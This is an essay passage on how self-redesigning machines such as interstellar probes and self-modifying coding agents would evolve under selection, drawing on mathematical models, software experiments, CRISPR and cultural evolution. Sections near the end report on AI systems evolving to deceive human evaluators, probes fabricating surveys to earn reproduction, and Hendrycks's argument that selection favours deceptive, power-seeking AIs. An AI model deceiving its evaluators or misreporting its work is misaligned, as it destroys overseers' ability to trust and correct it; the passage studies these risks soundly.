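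Mean fitness over the first five generations is 1, 1, 1.25, 1.45 and 1.55. The two types of successor average exactly their parent's fitness, so the machines are no better than chance at improving fitness by design. The transmission term of the Price equation is therefore zero, and selection produces the whole rise. The mean never falls, and because the founder's exponent is 2, the mean must eventually approach 2.

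### Two conditions on what designers pass on

Harris identifies two conditions that separate this tree from the single declining line and rule out such a decline. Both use a minimum share η (the Greek letter eta), which could be 10 per cent or one in a million as long as it is the same for every program.

Under η-preservation, at least a share η of each program's successors are at least as fit as the program itself. A program could meet this condition by sometimes proposing itself as its own successor. Under this condition, the population's long-run growth factor is at least η times f*, where f* is the highest fitness that any program in the tree can reach. This guarantee is weak because it still allows the population to die out. For example, if f* is 3 and η is 10 per cent, the lower bound on the growth factor is only 0.3.

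Mean fitness doesn't have to settle down either. In Harris's counterexample, each program in a main line has a fitness of 1, and a share η of its successors continue the line. The rest are dead ends in one generation and mediocre designs in the next. If η is a half and the mediocre designs have a fitness of a half, the formulas give a mean fitness that swings between 0.4 and 0.625 for ever, even though the best design never disappears.

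The stronger condition, η-locking, requires at least a share η of each program's successors to be locked copies. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies. If η-locking holds and fitness has an upper bound, the population's mean fitness approaches the highest reachable value, and the share of programs whose fitness is noticeably below that value goes to zero.

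To illustrate the proof, suppose the highest reachable fitness is 3 and at least 10 per cent of every program's successors are locked. Choose a threshold slightly below the maximum, say 2.9. Some reachable program must have a fitness above 2.9, or the maximum would not be 3, so suppose one has 2.95. Its locked copies lose nothing to redesign, so they multiply by 2.95 every generation.

The remainder is the whole population apart from locked copies with a fitness above 2.9. Any program with a fitness of 2.9 or less multiplies by at most 2.9. An unlocked program with a fitness above 2.9 can have a fitness of up to 3, but at least a tenth of its successors are locked copies fit enough to leave the remainder, so it adds at most 2.7 programs to the remainder. Locked copies produce only themselves, so those above 2.9 add nothing to it. The remainder therefore grows by a factor of at most 2.9, while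 the locked line grows by a factor of 2.95, so by the takeover criterion the locked copies above the threshold take over. The same reasoning works for thresholds closer to 3, such as 2.99 or 2.999, so the mean fitness approaches 3.

The argument fails if fitness has no upper bound. A new design can then be so fit that its successors outnumber all the locked copies made before it, even though most of those successors are useless. Mean fitness still reaches arbitrarily high values at some times, but Harris could not determine whether it also keeps falling back. Probes' fitness would probably be bounded, since a star system holds a limited amount of material for building daughters.

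### How faithful copying can help selection

In Harris's model, variation comes from design, so faithful copying doesn't remove it. It also preserves whatever the designers have already found.

Suppose probe design X launches three daughters per generation, but half are failed experiments in redesign. Design Y launches two, and only a tenth are failed experiments. X passes its design to an average of 1.5 daughters and Y to 1.8, so Y takes over even though X launches more daughters. If both copied themselves faithfully, the figures would be 3 and 2, and X would take over. A design's success therefore depends more closely on its fitness when copying is more faithful. Harris describes the biological version of this effect, which geneticists call survival of the flattest. Genotypes on a tall, narrow fitness peak lose most of their offspring to harmful mutations, and a population on a lower but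 broader peak can displace them. Experiments with viruses have confirmed the effect.

Organisms can't produce strictly locked copies, because their genomes keep mutating, but a machine with good error correction nearly can. If damage spoiled 1 per cent of copies, the locked line in the proof would grow by 2.92 per generation instead of 2.95. With Wiley's 256-digit checksum, the loss to undetected errors would be too small to measure. So the error correction that engineers recommend to prevent accidental mutants would also let a successful designed variant persist indefinitely without deteriorating.

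Computer scientists established a similar result for genetic algorithms, which search for good solutions by mutating and recombining candidates. Rudolph proved in *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms* (1994) that the standard version never converges to the best solution, wherever it starts, but that variants which always keep the best solution found so far do converge. *Evolutionary Automata and Deep Evolutionary Computation* (2024) states both requirements: the search must be able to reach every possible design, and it must never lose the best one. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), a system of self-modifying coding agents, archives every agent it discovers, not only the best. In these systems a supervising program stores the good solutions, and in the genetic algorithms it also has to recognise the best one. Locked probes would need no supervisor, because the better designs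 would leave more copies.

A locked daughter must carry an exact copy of the blueprint and be unable, or never inclined, to change it. Perfect copying alone doesn't ensure this, since it preserves nothing if every probe edits every daughter's blueprint. If a probe sends out some daughters unedited but still able to redesign their own daughters, it meets only the weaker condition, η-preservation.

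Locking isn't necessary for fitness to rise either. The tree of coin-tossing designers contains no locked copies, yet its mean fitness still approaches the maximum. Harris proved that locking is enough, whatever the rest of the tree looks like and however bad the designers are.

With bounded fitness, locked copies eventually make up almost the entire population. If a probe fleet satisfied all of Harris's conditions, redesign would produce the winning variants, and then nearly all the probes would be descendants that no longer redesign themselves.

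### Fitness and the builders' aims

The population approaches the highest reachable *fitness*, but the fittest probes may not do what their builders want. A probe that used the same resources per daughter as designs A and B, but none on the survey, would launch 2.5 daughters. If some series of redesigns can produce that probe, and none can produce a fitter one, η-locking would fill the fleet with probes that do no surveying.

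Harris also considers how people might reward the wrong thing. He supposes that an AI's fitness is the sum of two parts that evolve independently, one earned by real capability and the other by deceiving its human evaluators. If capability can contribute at most 2.5 and deception at most 0.5, only a program with the maximum of both reaches 3. Under η-locking with bounded fitness, the population therefore maximises deception along with capability. Successors could also inherit the results of evaluators' mistakes. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes how an evaluator that overlooks permission violations may keep accepting unsafe changes, which later versions then reuse.

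For probes, this matters if permission to reproduce depends on what they report. Suppose controllers let a probe launch daughters only after it transmits a finished survey. A design that fabricates surveys avoids the work of doing them and launches more daughters. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for deceiving people, though programs could still evolve to exploit flaws in the tests. His result also depends heavily on independence. If deceptive designs were worse at building capable successors, designs might not be able to reach the maximum of both.

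### Where probes depart from the model

Human control over fitness is the assumption that probes most obviously break, but it matters least to the theorems. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from open environments. They want people to keep absolute central control over the reproduction of AI systems, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. If probes take a century to build daughters, the figure Tipler uses, controllers at home could approve each launch without delaying it only for probes within about 50 light years. A probe on the far side of the galaxy could wait 200,000 years for an answer. Beyond a few dozen light years, then, a fleet is an ecosystem unless its probes wait for permission. Harris's proofs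 still apply there because they take each design's fitness as given, whoever or whatever sets it, but his advice about choosing the fitness criteria well no longer applies.

A more serious problem for the model is that a probe's fitness depends on where it is. Harris gives each program one fixed fitness, but the fitness of the aluminium-wired probe varied with the supply of copper. On the earlier route through one copper-poor system and three copper-rich ones, a lineage locked to the aluminium design grows by an average factor of 3.7 per hop, one locked to the standard design by 4.0, and one that redesigns its daughters at each stop by 4.4. Locking either design would therefore be a handicap, though locking a blueprint that includes an instruction to switch wiring according to the copper supply would not.

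Rivals can alter fitness too. If crowding cuts every design's number of daughters by the same proportion, each design's share of the population stays the same. But at the edge of the expansion, a probe's success depends on how fast its neighbours build. Harris leaves out all such interaction between lineages. With it, there may be no single highest fitness to approach, because the best design against one set of neighbours may do badly against another.

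The tree also gives every program exactly one parent, so branches never merge. Harris acknowledges that this excludes communication, recombination and the reuse of parts from older systems. Probes with radios could do all three, so a declining lineage could survive by adopting a more successful lineage's furnace design. Sharing could also help preserve good designs, since a design broadcast to a thousand probes is hard to lose.

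Finally, the theorems describe what happens as the number of generations goes to infinity, but they don't establish how many generations it takes. In the proof's example, the locked line gains at least 1.7 per cent per generation on everything below the threshold. That compounds to a factor of only 1.9 over the 37 generations of a doubling population, but to about 700 trillion over 2,000 generations at the moving edge, if the advantage lasts that long.

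The size of the fleet raises a similar difficulty. Harris's equations allow arbitrarily small amounts of a design, but real fleets consist of whole probes. Suppose an exceptionally fit design has a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of arising each time a probe builds a daughter. In the equations, it makes up 10⁻¹⁵ of the population from the first generation, and its locked copies can grow until they dominate. In a fleet that builds 100 billion daughters in total, the chance that any probe of this design appears is about 1 in 10,000.

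## Computer and robot experiments with inherited improvements

Experiments can measure how much faster machines improve when offspring inherit what their parents learned or redesigned, and show when such inheritance slows improvement. However, they can't run for the unlimited time that Harris's proofs assume.

Most of these experiments compare two kinds of inheritance. In both, a machine gets better at some task during its life, and the better machines leave more offspring. With *Lamarckian* inheritance, the offspring start from the parent's improved version. With *Baldwinian* inheritance, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin, they start from the instructions that the parent started with. A probe that rewires itself with aluminium but gives its daughters the old blueprint follows the Baldwinian pattern.

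### Learning that offspring inherit

In the early 1990s David Ackley and Michael Littman, computer scientists at the telephone research company Bellcore, tested both arrangements on a parallel computer with 16,000 processors. Kevin Kelly describes the work in his book *Out of Control*. Each processor held 64 small programs, about a million in all, and every program worked on the same problem. Each had two copies of its code, an inherited "gene" and a "body" that could change during its life. When a changed body solved the problem better, the supervising software picked that program to mate. The chosen programs passed on their original genes in one run and their improved bodies in the other. The second run found solutions almost twice as good, at least on the complicated problems they tried.

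Kelly also explains why animals don't pass on acquired improvements. For a blacksmith to pass on his biceps, his body would need a way to find which changes to his genes would produce them, and many genes interact to build an arm. A computer program avoids this problem because its code is both gene and body. A probe's body is separate from its blueprint, but if the probe designed a new part, it already has the drawings to add to the blueprint. Adjustments it made by trial and error, such as running a furnace slightly hot to make up for a worn valve, would be harder to translate into blueprint changes.

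Newer work supports the general value of learning. *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* (2026) tests Lamarckian and Baldwinian evolution on two standard network problems. The first is to find the largest set of points with no two linked, and the second is to divide the points into two groups so that the division cuts the most links. Both methods consistently beat evolution without learning.

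Inherited learning can still do worse than uninherited learning, even on a problem that never changes. On some mathematical functions, Baldwinian evolution finds the best solution, while Lamarckian evolution and evolution without learning both settle on a second-best one. In a landscape of possible designs where height is performance, learning means walking uphill. If offspring inherit the improved designs, the whole population soon gathers on the peaks it has already found. Without that inheritance, the population's instructions stay scattered over the slopes, and some may lie near a higher peak.

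### When the environment changes

Inherited learning can become a handicap when the environment changes. In simulations described in *Evolving Learnable Neural Networks under Changing Environments* (Sasaki and Tokoro, 1999), individuals controlled by small neural networks had to learn which materials were food and which were poison. The researchers varied how much of this learning offspring inherited and changed the rules that separated food from poison. Populations that inherited less of the learning behaved more stably and adapted better to the changes, and those that inherited none of it adapted best. Using a simple model, Paenke, Sendhoff and colleagues (2007) found in *On the Adaptive Disadvantage of Lamarckianism in Rapidly Changing Environments* that inheriting what parents had learned sped up adaptation to new conditions but could leave the population less prepared for the next change.

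Whether inheriting learned habits saves trials depends on how often the environment changes between generations. Suppose a machine needs 10 trials to learn a task from a neutral start, none if it inherits the right habits, and 20 if it inherits the wrong ones, because it has to unlearn them first. If the environment stays the same from one generation to the next with probability p, a machine that inherits its habits needs 20(1 − p) trials on average, which is fewer than 10 when p is above a half. If the environment reverses every generation, p is zero and that machine always needs 20.

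Robot studies seemed to contradict the food-and-poison result. In *Lamarckian Evolution of Simulated Modular Robots* (2019), Jelisavcic and colleagues found that robots performed better when they inherited their parents' optimised controllers instead of the initial ones. Luo and colleagues reported a similar benefit in 2023. In 2025 they changed the ground from flat to rugged partway through evolution, and the robots that inherited learned controllers adapted faster.

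De Bruin, Glette and Ellefsen (2026) offered an explanation in *Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*. They separately tested two properties of environmental change. One is conflict, meaning that what works in one environment does harm in the other. The other is predictability, meaning that the robot can detect which environment it is in.

Their simulated robots were built on a grid from up to 25 soft and rigid blocks, some of which could stretch and shrink like muscles. Bodies evolved by random mutation, in populations of 100 over 100 generations, and each robot had 50 attempts to learn to control its body. In the Lamarckian version, offspring started from the best control settings their parents had learned. In the other version, they started from slightly mutated copies of the settings their parents had before learning. The researchers set the selection rule, distance travelled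 in the required direction, and ran every condition 20 times with each of two learning methods.

On rugged ground, inherited learning helped however much the terrain changed between generations. A robot that could cross one set of bumps could usually cross another. Then the researchers put the robots on flat ground and reversed the required direction every generation. Uninherited learning did better there, because the habits that had worked best for a parent moved its offspring the wrong way. When the researchers added a sensor that told the robot which direction to take, inherited learning did better again. Reinforcement learning, one of the two learning methods, performed worst of all when it had inheritance but no sensor, and best when it had both. The sensor didn't help robots that hadn't inherited what their parents had learned.

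de Bruin and colleagues conclude that inherited learning loses only when changes are both conflicting and unpredictable. Food that turns into poison fits this description, if nothing warns the learner beforehand. Copper supply is a conflicting change for the aluminium probe, but a predictable one, because the probe can assay the local rock before it builds anything. The robots with sensors evolved something like the standing instruction to use aluminium wherever copper runs short.

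The evidence for this rule is still narrow. The team tested only one kind of conflict, left against right. Offspring also inherited only learned control settings, never a learned improvement to the body, and a probe's wiring and furnaces matter at least as much as the software that runs them.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

A robot that learns by trial and error has little that resembles a designer. Coding agents come closer. These programs use a large language model to edit software, which can include their own code.

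*Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a system that starts with one such agent and produces 80 redesigned ones, one after another. The supervising program picks a parent from the archive of earlier agents. The parent reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature, and adds it to a copy of its code. The copy joins the archive only if it runs and can still edit code, so every archived agent can have offspring. The underlying language model never changes. The agents inherit tools and working methods, such as replacing a few lines of a file instead of rewriting all of it, or making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

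Over the 80 redesigns, the best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Two comparison runs did worse. In one, the original agent made all the edits, so the designer never improved, and progress soon slowed. The other kept only the latest working version, and further improvement became harder after a bad edit. The line leading to the best SWE-bench agent included two redesigns, at the 4th and 56th steps, that scored below their parents. The archive kept other versions available for redesign while this line recovered.

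The researchers wrote the rule for choosing parents, and the agents couldn't alter it. An agent's chance of reproducing rose with its test score and fell with the number of working offspring it already had. The second effect is the reverse of natural selection, in which a type with many offspring has more chances to have grandchildren. *Darwin Gödel Machine* warns that optimising for a benchmark alone can introduce unwanted behaviour even while the score improves.

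*Huxley-Gödel Machine* reported that agents with high scores don't always produce good descendants. Its system therefore rates an agent by its *clade*, which is the agent and all its descendants. It pools the clade's passed and failed tests and uses the totals to choose which agent produces the next redesign. For example, one agent might pass 6 of 10 tests and its descendants 20 of 50, while a second agent passes only 4 of 10 but its descendants pass 32 of 50. The clade totals are 26 and 36 out of 60, so the second agent is more likely to be chosen. The choice includes some randomness, which gives clades with few results a chance. Harris's lineage exponent also rates a program by its descendants, but it uses their number rather than the tests they pass.

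*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) directly compared the earlier system with a successor. Both started from the same agent, used the same language model, and had the same budget of 200 test runs and 24 redesigns. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Test | Starting agent | Huxley machine | Mendel machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3 | 73.3 | 78.3 |
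| Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8 | 77.9 | 93.2 |
| SWE-bench Pro, after evolving on Polyglot | 16.7 | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, after evolving on Polyglot | 41.7 | 43.3 | 55.0 |

The Mendel machine adds two ways of redesigning an agent. One compares the agent's attempts at different tasks to tell recurring weaknesses from chance failures. The other shows the agent how a member of another lineage tackled the same task and has it write its own version of what worked. Without this borrowing between lineages, the Polyglot score dropped from 93.2 to 74.6 per cent. Harris's model omits such borrowing, so it may understate how fast designs improve among probes that can radio each other.

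On SWE-bench Verified, the two machines differ by only three tasks out of 60, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited how many independent runs they could report. The Polyglot gap is much larger. The third row matters most for probes, because the agent that the Huxley machine evolved on Polyglot got slightly worse at an unfamiliar kind of work, so its inherited improvements were partly specific to Polyglot.

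Scores from separate publications are a poor guide to which method works best. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 50.0 per cent for the Darwin machine, 56.7 for the Huxley machine and 78.3 for the Mendel machine, all on subsets of SWE-bench. The machines used different language models, and the Mendel machine's starting agent already scored higher than the other two machines' final agents.

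### Competing programs in Core War

A fixed test leaves out rivals, whose designs also change. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) studied rivalry in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more small programs, called warriors, share the memory of a simulated computer, and each tries to crash the others and be the last running. A warrior can overwrite its opponents' instructions or its own.

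In these experiments a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and edited the warriors. In each round it produced many variants, and a supervising program kept those that did best against the champions of earlier rounds. The winner became the next champion. A battle with N warriors was worth N points, spread evenly over time and shared at each moment among the warriors still running. If two warriors fought and one crashed halfway through, the survivor got 1.5 points and the loser 0.5.

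Without selection, the model wrote warriors that beat only 1.7 per cent of 294 human-written opponents on average. The team then ran a separate evolution against each of the 294. Together, the resulting warriors beat or tied with 96.3 per cent of the human-written programs, but a typical one beat or tied with only 27.9 per cent, because each had adapted to the opponent it had trained against. When the opponents were a growing list of past champions, later warriors did better against human-written programs they had not trained against. One beat about 80 per cent of these.

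Warriors evolved against a changing series of rivals had more general ability than those evolved against a single fixed one, which became specialists. A probe lineage that keeps meeting new competitors might also develop general ability. However, a Core War champion always faces opponents from the past, while a probe's real neighbours would be redesigning themselves at the same time. Across 96 separate runs, the warriors' behaviour also grew more alike over the rounds, though their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues describe this convergence as weak, and it appears only when they pool many runs.

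Some warriors formed loops in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, so none of them was the fittest. Harris's model excludes such loops. Training against ten past champions instead of one reduced the number of loops by 77 per cent but did not eliminate them. The best warriors also tended to be those that started many parallel copies of their own running process, because an opponent has to stop every copy. The scoring rule therefore favoured programs that multiplied within the game, although it directly rewarded only survival.

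Other researchers have begun to let part of the test evolve too. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewing agent evolves together with the coding agent it reviews. A full run of the Polyglot benchmark still follows the review.

### Self-replicators that hardly evolve

In Avida, a virtual world that biologists use to study evolution, programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. In the simplest setting, programs that copy themselves faster leave more offspring, without anyone scoring them. These experiments test whether self-replication by itself makes evolution possible. They don't test design, because the variation comes from random mutation.

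In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015), LaBar, Adami and Hintze generated 3 billion random programs and found 170 that could replicate. They evolved each one in ten runs of 1,000 generations, with populations of 3,600. Most more than doubled their fitness, and the team classed the roughly 3 per cent that did not as evolutionarily sterile. In another test, they also rewarded programs for performing logical operations. All 58 random replicators of one length acquired at least one such ability in at least one run. The standard Avida ancestor, which was written by hand, was the least evolvable by this measure and acquired any such ability in only one of ten runs.

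That gives Drexler's view only a little support, because most of the replicators did evolve. But researchers use Avida's programming language for evolution experiments, and Drexler had brittle engineered machines in mind.

A follow-up paper, *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (LaBar, Hintze and Adami, 2015), found 75 replicators with a fixed length of 15 instructions. With random mutation switched off, 22 copied themselves exactly. The other 53 produced offspring that differed from themselves because their own instructions put some of the copied code in the wrong place. These differences were heritable, but neither random nor designed. They tended not to last, since these lines eventually gave rise to exact copiers.

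The same experiments showed that selection for fast copying can leave programs less able to evolve other abilities. The largest group had 62 members, whose copying routine was easy to speed up. When the team rewarded logical operations from the start, 26 of the 62 evolved at least one. When the programs first spent 1,000 generations under selection for copying speed alone, only 7 did, because mutations that sped up copying had filled the parts of the program where the new abilities would have arisen. In a smaller group with a more awkward copying routine, 10 of 12 evolved new abilities whether or not they were first selected for speed. A fleet at the edge of an expansion might lose abilities in a similar way if selection favoured fast building for long enough. But a probe that can redesign itself could add memory and start again, which a program of 15 instructions can't.

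### Selection by score and selection by daughters

Avida is unusual because the programs' own copying determines which of them have offspring. In Ackley and Littman's runs, the robot studies, the coding agents and Core War, a supervising program measured a quantity that people had chosen and then selected which machines would reproduce. An agent in the Darwin machine's archive would gain nothing by spending all its effort on copying itself, because it can't add its own copies to the archive, whereas a free probe would gain immediately. In the terms of Müller and colleagues, these supervised experiments are breeder experiments, and a distant fleet is an ecosystem. The experiments show that inherited redesign can quickly raise whatever people measure, but not how quickly it would raise the number of daughters when nobody is rewarding that.

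The simulation in *Dynamics of Darwinian versus Baldwinian versus Lamarckian evolution* (2023) comes closer to the probes' situation. Simple agents have to gather resources before they can replicate, and three types compete in the same world: those that don't learn, those that learn but don't pass on what they learned, and those whose offspring inherit it. The third type usually won when learning took few resources. Its advantage shrank as learning, or replication by learners, required more. For a probe, learning takes time and material. If it spends 50 years testing a new furnace that saves each later generation 10 years, the lineage needs five further generations to recover the time, and it can't recover it at all if each new star calls for a different furnace. But the agents only had to match a string of digits set by their environment, which is far simpler than engineering.

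Ackley also once redesigned creatures himself, in a simulated world where they competed, reproduced and died. According to *Out of Control*, he found that his best evolved creatures were ignoring some of the available resources, so he edited their code to use those resources and returned the creatures to the world. Individually, the edited creatures scored higher than any before them, but their population was always smaller than that of the unedited ones, even though Ackley had built the world and could inspect every part of it. He doubted that the edited creatures would last more than 300 generations, but that figure was a guess, and this is one anecdote about one simulated world.

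## Directed inheritance in microbes, culture and technology

Many bacteria alter their own DNA in response to a threat and pass the change on, with no supervising program to score the results. In that respect they resemble distant probes more than most of the computer experiments do, although the change they make is very simple.

### How bacteria record a virus

The system is called CRISPR-Cas, and biologists know it best as the source of a gene-editing tool. A bacterium that has it carries a stretch of DNA, the CRISPR array, in which one short sequence repeats over and over. Between the repeats sit *spacers*, typically 30 to 40 DNA letters long, which are mostly pieces of past invaders. The biologist Eugene Koonin, in *CRISPR* (2019), describes three stages:

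1. Proteins attach to the DNA of an invading virus, cut out a short piece and insert it into the array as a new spacer.
2. The cell makes an RNA copy of the array, and proteins chop it into short guides, each containing one spacer.
3. If a virus with matching DNA enters the cell, the guide sticks to the match and a cutting protein destroys the viral DNA.

The array is part of the genome, so when the cell divides, both new cells inherit the spacer and its protection.

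In *Is evolution Darwinian or/and Lamarckian?*, Koonin and Wolf (2009) set three criteria for Lamarckian change. Something in the environment must cause a heritable change, the change must target the relevant genes, and it must help the organism cope with whatever caused it. In the Darwinian scheme, the environment only selects among changes that arise at random. CRISPR meets all three criteria, since a virus triggers the insertion of a piece of its DNA, the piece goes into the CRISPR array, and the bacterium becomes resistant to that virus. The aluminium probe would meet them too, but it has to work out a design, whereas the bacterium only inserts a piece of viral DNA into an existing site.

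Seven years later, Koonin and Wolf (2016) qualified their claim in *Just how Lamarckian is CRISPR-Cas immunity*. A spacer taken from the cell's own DNA directs the cutting protein to cut that DNA, which usually kills the cell, so a directed system has to distinguish viral DNA from its own. They discuss an experiment on the bacterium *Streptococcus thermophilus* in which researchers disabled the cutting protein, so these mistakes were no longer fatal. The overwhelming majority of the new spacers came from the bacterium's own genome. With a working protein, then, most cells that acquired spacers would die and the few that happened to pick up viral DNA would survive, which is random variation followed by selection. A different version of the system, in *Escherichia coli*, picks up 100 to 1,000 times more foreign DNA than its own. Koonin and Wolf still count that version as Lamarckian, and they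 now see a continuum between directed change and random variation with selection.

Survivors look much the same whether their changes were well aimed or selection removed the bad ones. Only about 7 per cent of known spacers match any sequence in the databases, but Koonin reports that nearly all of those come from viruses or other mobile DNA, because cells with the wrong spacers have died out. Similarly, the working designs at the edge of a probe expansion could look like the work of excellent engineers even if most redesigned daughters had failed.

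### What selection does to directed changes

Watson, Capria and colleagues (2024), in *CRISPR-Cas in Pseudomonas aeruginosa provides transient population-level immunity against high phage exposures*, studied what happens after the spacers are in place. Their bacteria could become resistant by acquiring a spacer, or through an ordinary mutation that removed or altered the hair-like structure on the cell surface that the virus attaches to.

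With a starting dose of about 1,000 viruses, 93 per cent of the bacteria had CRISPR immunity after five days and 3 per cent were surface mutants. This mixture stayed fairly stable until the experiment ended on day 12. With a dose of 10 million, 55 per cent had CRISPR immunity after two days and 39 per cent were surface mutants, which then steadily replaced the CRISPR-immune cells. This is probably because the virus can still enter a CRISPR-immune cell and harm it before the cell's defence takes effect, whereas a surface mutant keeps the virus out. Without the virus, the team found no difference in fitness between the two types.

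So under heavy attack, a change aimed at the threat lost to one that arose by chance. Lack of variety doesn't explain this, because in a longer run at the high dose, the populations had about 16,000 different arrays by day 2, enough to cover all 5,377 available target sites on the virus.

The replacement also harmed the population. When Watson and colleagues added more virus on day 5, the bacteria wiped it out in all six populations. By day 10 only about a quarter of the cells still had CRISPR immunity, and virus added that day survived for the rest of the 30 days. Selection had favoured cells that protected themselves over cells that were better at eliminating the virus from the population. A limit on replication could disappear from a probe fleet for a similar reason, if it benefits every probe in a system but puts each probe that follows it at a disadvantage.

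The parallel with probes is imperfect because the winning bacteria were random mutants, which perfect copying would rule out. In a fleet, the rival would have to be another designed variant, and a competent designer might notice the better solution and adopt it. The experiment establishes that directed changes are still subject to selection, but it doesn't measure how often well-engineered ones would lose.

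Probes would also differ from bacteria in how they lose unused changes. Koonin and Wolf noted in 2009 that even closely related bacteria carry different spacers, apparently because a spacer decays soon after its virus disappears. A single mutation can make the spacer useless, and without the virus, selection no longer removes bacteria with damaged copies. A probe's error correction would preserve an unused aluminium design until a designer deleted it or a fitter variant displaced the probes carrying it.

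In *Darwin's goldmine is still open* (2012), the microbiologist Patrick Forterre rejects the Lamarckian label altogether, arguing that a spacer is just another kind of variation. Only some of the bacteria meet the virus, most of those die, and the new spacers last only while selection maintains them. There is little dispute about these facts, and the argument is largely over what to call them. For Lamarck, Forterre writes, all the members of a population change in the same way, which leaves no differences for natural selection to act on. Darwin also believed that organisms could inherit acquired traits, but he thought that individuals acquired them separately and that each trait still had to survive selection. Probes in a copper-poor region would fit Lamarck's account if they all switched to the same aluminium design, and Darwin's if only some of them did.

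### Guided variation in culture

In human culture, people sometimes deliberately improve what they inherit. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who helped found the mathematical study of cultural evolution in the 1980s, called one such process *guided variation*. A person learns a technique, improves it through experience and passes on the improved version. Selection is a separate process in which learners prefer to copy successful people or better techniques.

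Suppose ten boatbuilders each inherit a design, make it slightly faster by trial and error, and teach exactly one apprentice. The boats get faster in every generation, but every builder has the same number of pupils, so no design spreads at another's expense. The selection term is zero, and guided variation accounts for all of the improvement. If the apprentices instead choose the builder with the fastest boat, selection also contributes.

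Mesoudi (2020) simulated both processes in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*. Either one alone could move the population in a steady direction, as with Nettle's songs.

Selection worked faster in large populations, which contain more variants to choose from, while guided variation ran at the same speed regardless of population size. Someone comparing branches of a probe fleet could look for this pattern, provided the branches met similar conditions.

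In a second simulation, Mesoudi made the two forces oppose each other. People tended to drift towards an intuitive but useless practice, such as bloodletting, while selection favoured three series of increasingly effective treatments. With this tendency alone, every group ended up with the useless practice. With selection alone, separate groups typically settled on different treatments, and a little migration between them spread the best one everywhere. With both, treatments improved for a while, but people then reverted to the useless practice.

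### An experiment without selection

Thompson and Griffiths (2021), in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, isolated guided variation in a laboratory. They arranged 1,000 people into 100 chains of ten and had them design virtual arrowheads. Each person briefly saw the previous person's arrowhead, rebuilt it from memory and had four practice hunts to try out changes. Everyone inherited from one predecessor and passed a design to one successor, so good designs couldn't be copied by more people than poor ones.

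Four groups of chains faced the same problem, except that each had a different best shape. Another 250 people had only copied arrowheads from memory, which showed the shape people drift towards when no shape is rewarded. Designs scored 950 on average when the best arrowhead was close to that shape, and 856 when it was furthest away. The chains didn't improve significantly after the third generation, so more time wouldn't have closed the gap.

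Their mathematical model explains why. Let θ be some measurement of the inherited design, such as its length, and let μ be the value that people expect. The next person's design is

θ′ = θ + improvement from trials + λ(μ − θ) + random noise

where λ = σ²/(σ² + δ²). Here σ² measures how inaccurately people perceive the inherited design, and δ² measures how loosely they hold their expectations. If the two are equal, λ is a half. Someone who inherits a length of 140 but expects 100 is then pulled halfway back, to 120, before making any improvement. The chain settles where the improvements and the pull cancel out.

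With perfect copying, σ² is zero, so λ is zero and the pull disappears. On this model, a line of probes that copied perfectly could reach the best design by guided variation alone. Error correction would therefore help designed changes accumulate even without selection, but it wouldn't correct a bias in the redesigning itself, such as engineering software that never evaluates unfamiliar materials. The experiment had no comparison group in which people chose among rival designs, so it can't show how much selection would have added.

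### Violins and Darwin's fallen stones

Designers sometimes do worse than selection. Mesoudi describes a historical study of the sound holes in violins and their ancestors, which changed from simple circles in the 10th century to the modern f-shape in the 18th. The changes were gradual enough to have come from small, undirected errors in manufacture, with makers copying the instruments that happened to sound better. In the early 19th century, the makers Savart and Chanot used the science of their day to design new violins. Both designs sounded worse than the standard one, and neither survived.

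But violin acoustics are unusually hard to understand, and a probe that can simulate and test a part before building it has advantages that Savart lacked. Mesoudi himself does not think that human innovation is generally blind. In *Blind and Incremental or Directed and Disruptive* (2021), he argues that intentional design does not rule out cultural evolution, and that cultural variation is directed in various ways whose differences researchers should pay more attention to.

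The Harvard botanist Asa Gray, Darwin's leading supporter in America, raised a version of this question in 1860. He suggested that Darwin should assume that variation "has been led along certain beneficial lines", which would leave room for a divine plan. Darwin answered at the end of *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication* (1868) by imagining a builder who makes a house from stones that have fallen from a cliff, choosing wedge-shaped ones for the arches, long ones for the lintels and flat ones for the roof. Natural laws gave each stone its shape, but not for the sake of the house, which gets its form from the builder's choices.

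Gray's suggestion that variation is guided would be literally true of probes, because engineers would design the variants. Darwin's conclusion therefore can't simply carry over. If every variant that the designers produce surveys thoroughly, selection can only choose among thorough surveyors. His answer still applies to the extent that designers and selection may favour different probes. A designer may alter a furnace to free up time for surveying, but selection favours the altered furnace only if it leads to more daughter probes.

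### Selfish or domesticated machines

The same question divides writers on artificial intelligence. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems already meet the conditions for natural selection. Later systems can inherit traits from earlier ones without exact copying, since developers can imitate a successful system or reuse its training data. Competition between companies and between armed forces then favours the traits that work best, and Hendrycks expects these to include deception and the pursuit of power.

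He calls such systems selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own information, often at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. For example, a company might tell its AI never to break the law, while a less scrupulous rival tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The rival's AI has more options, so it will generally do better and more companies will adopt it.

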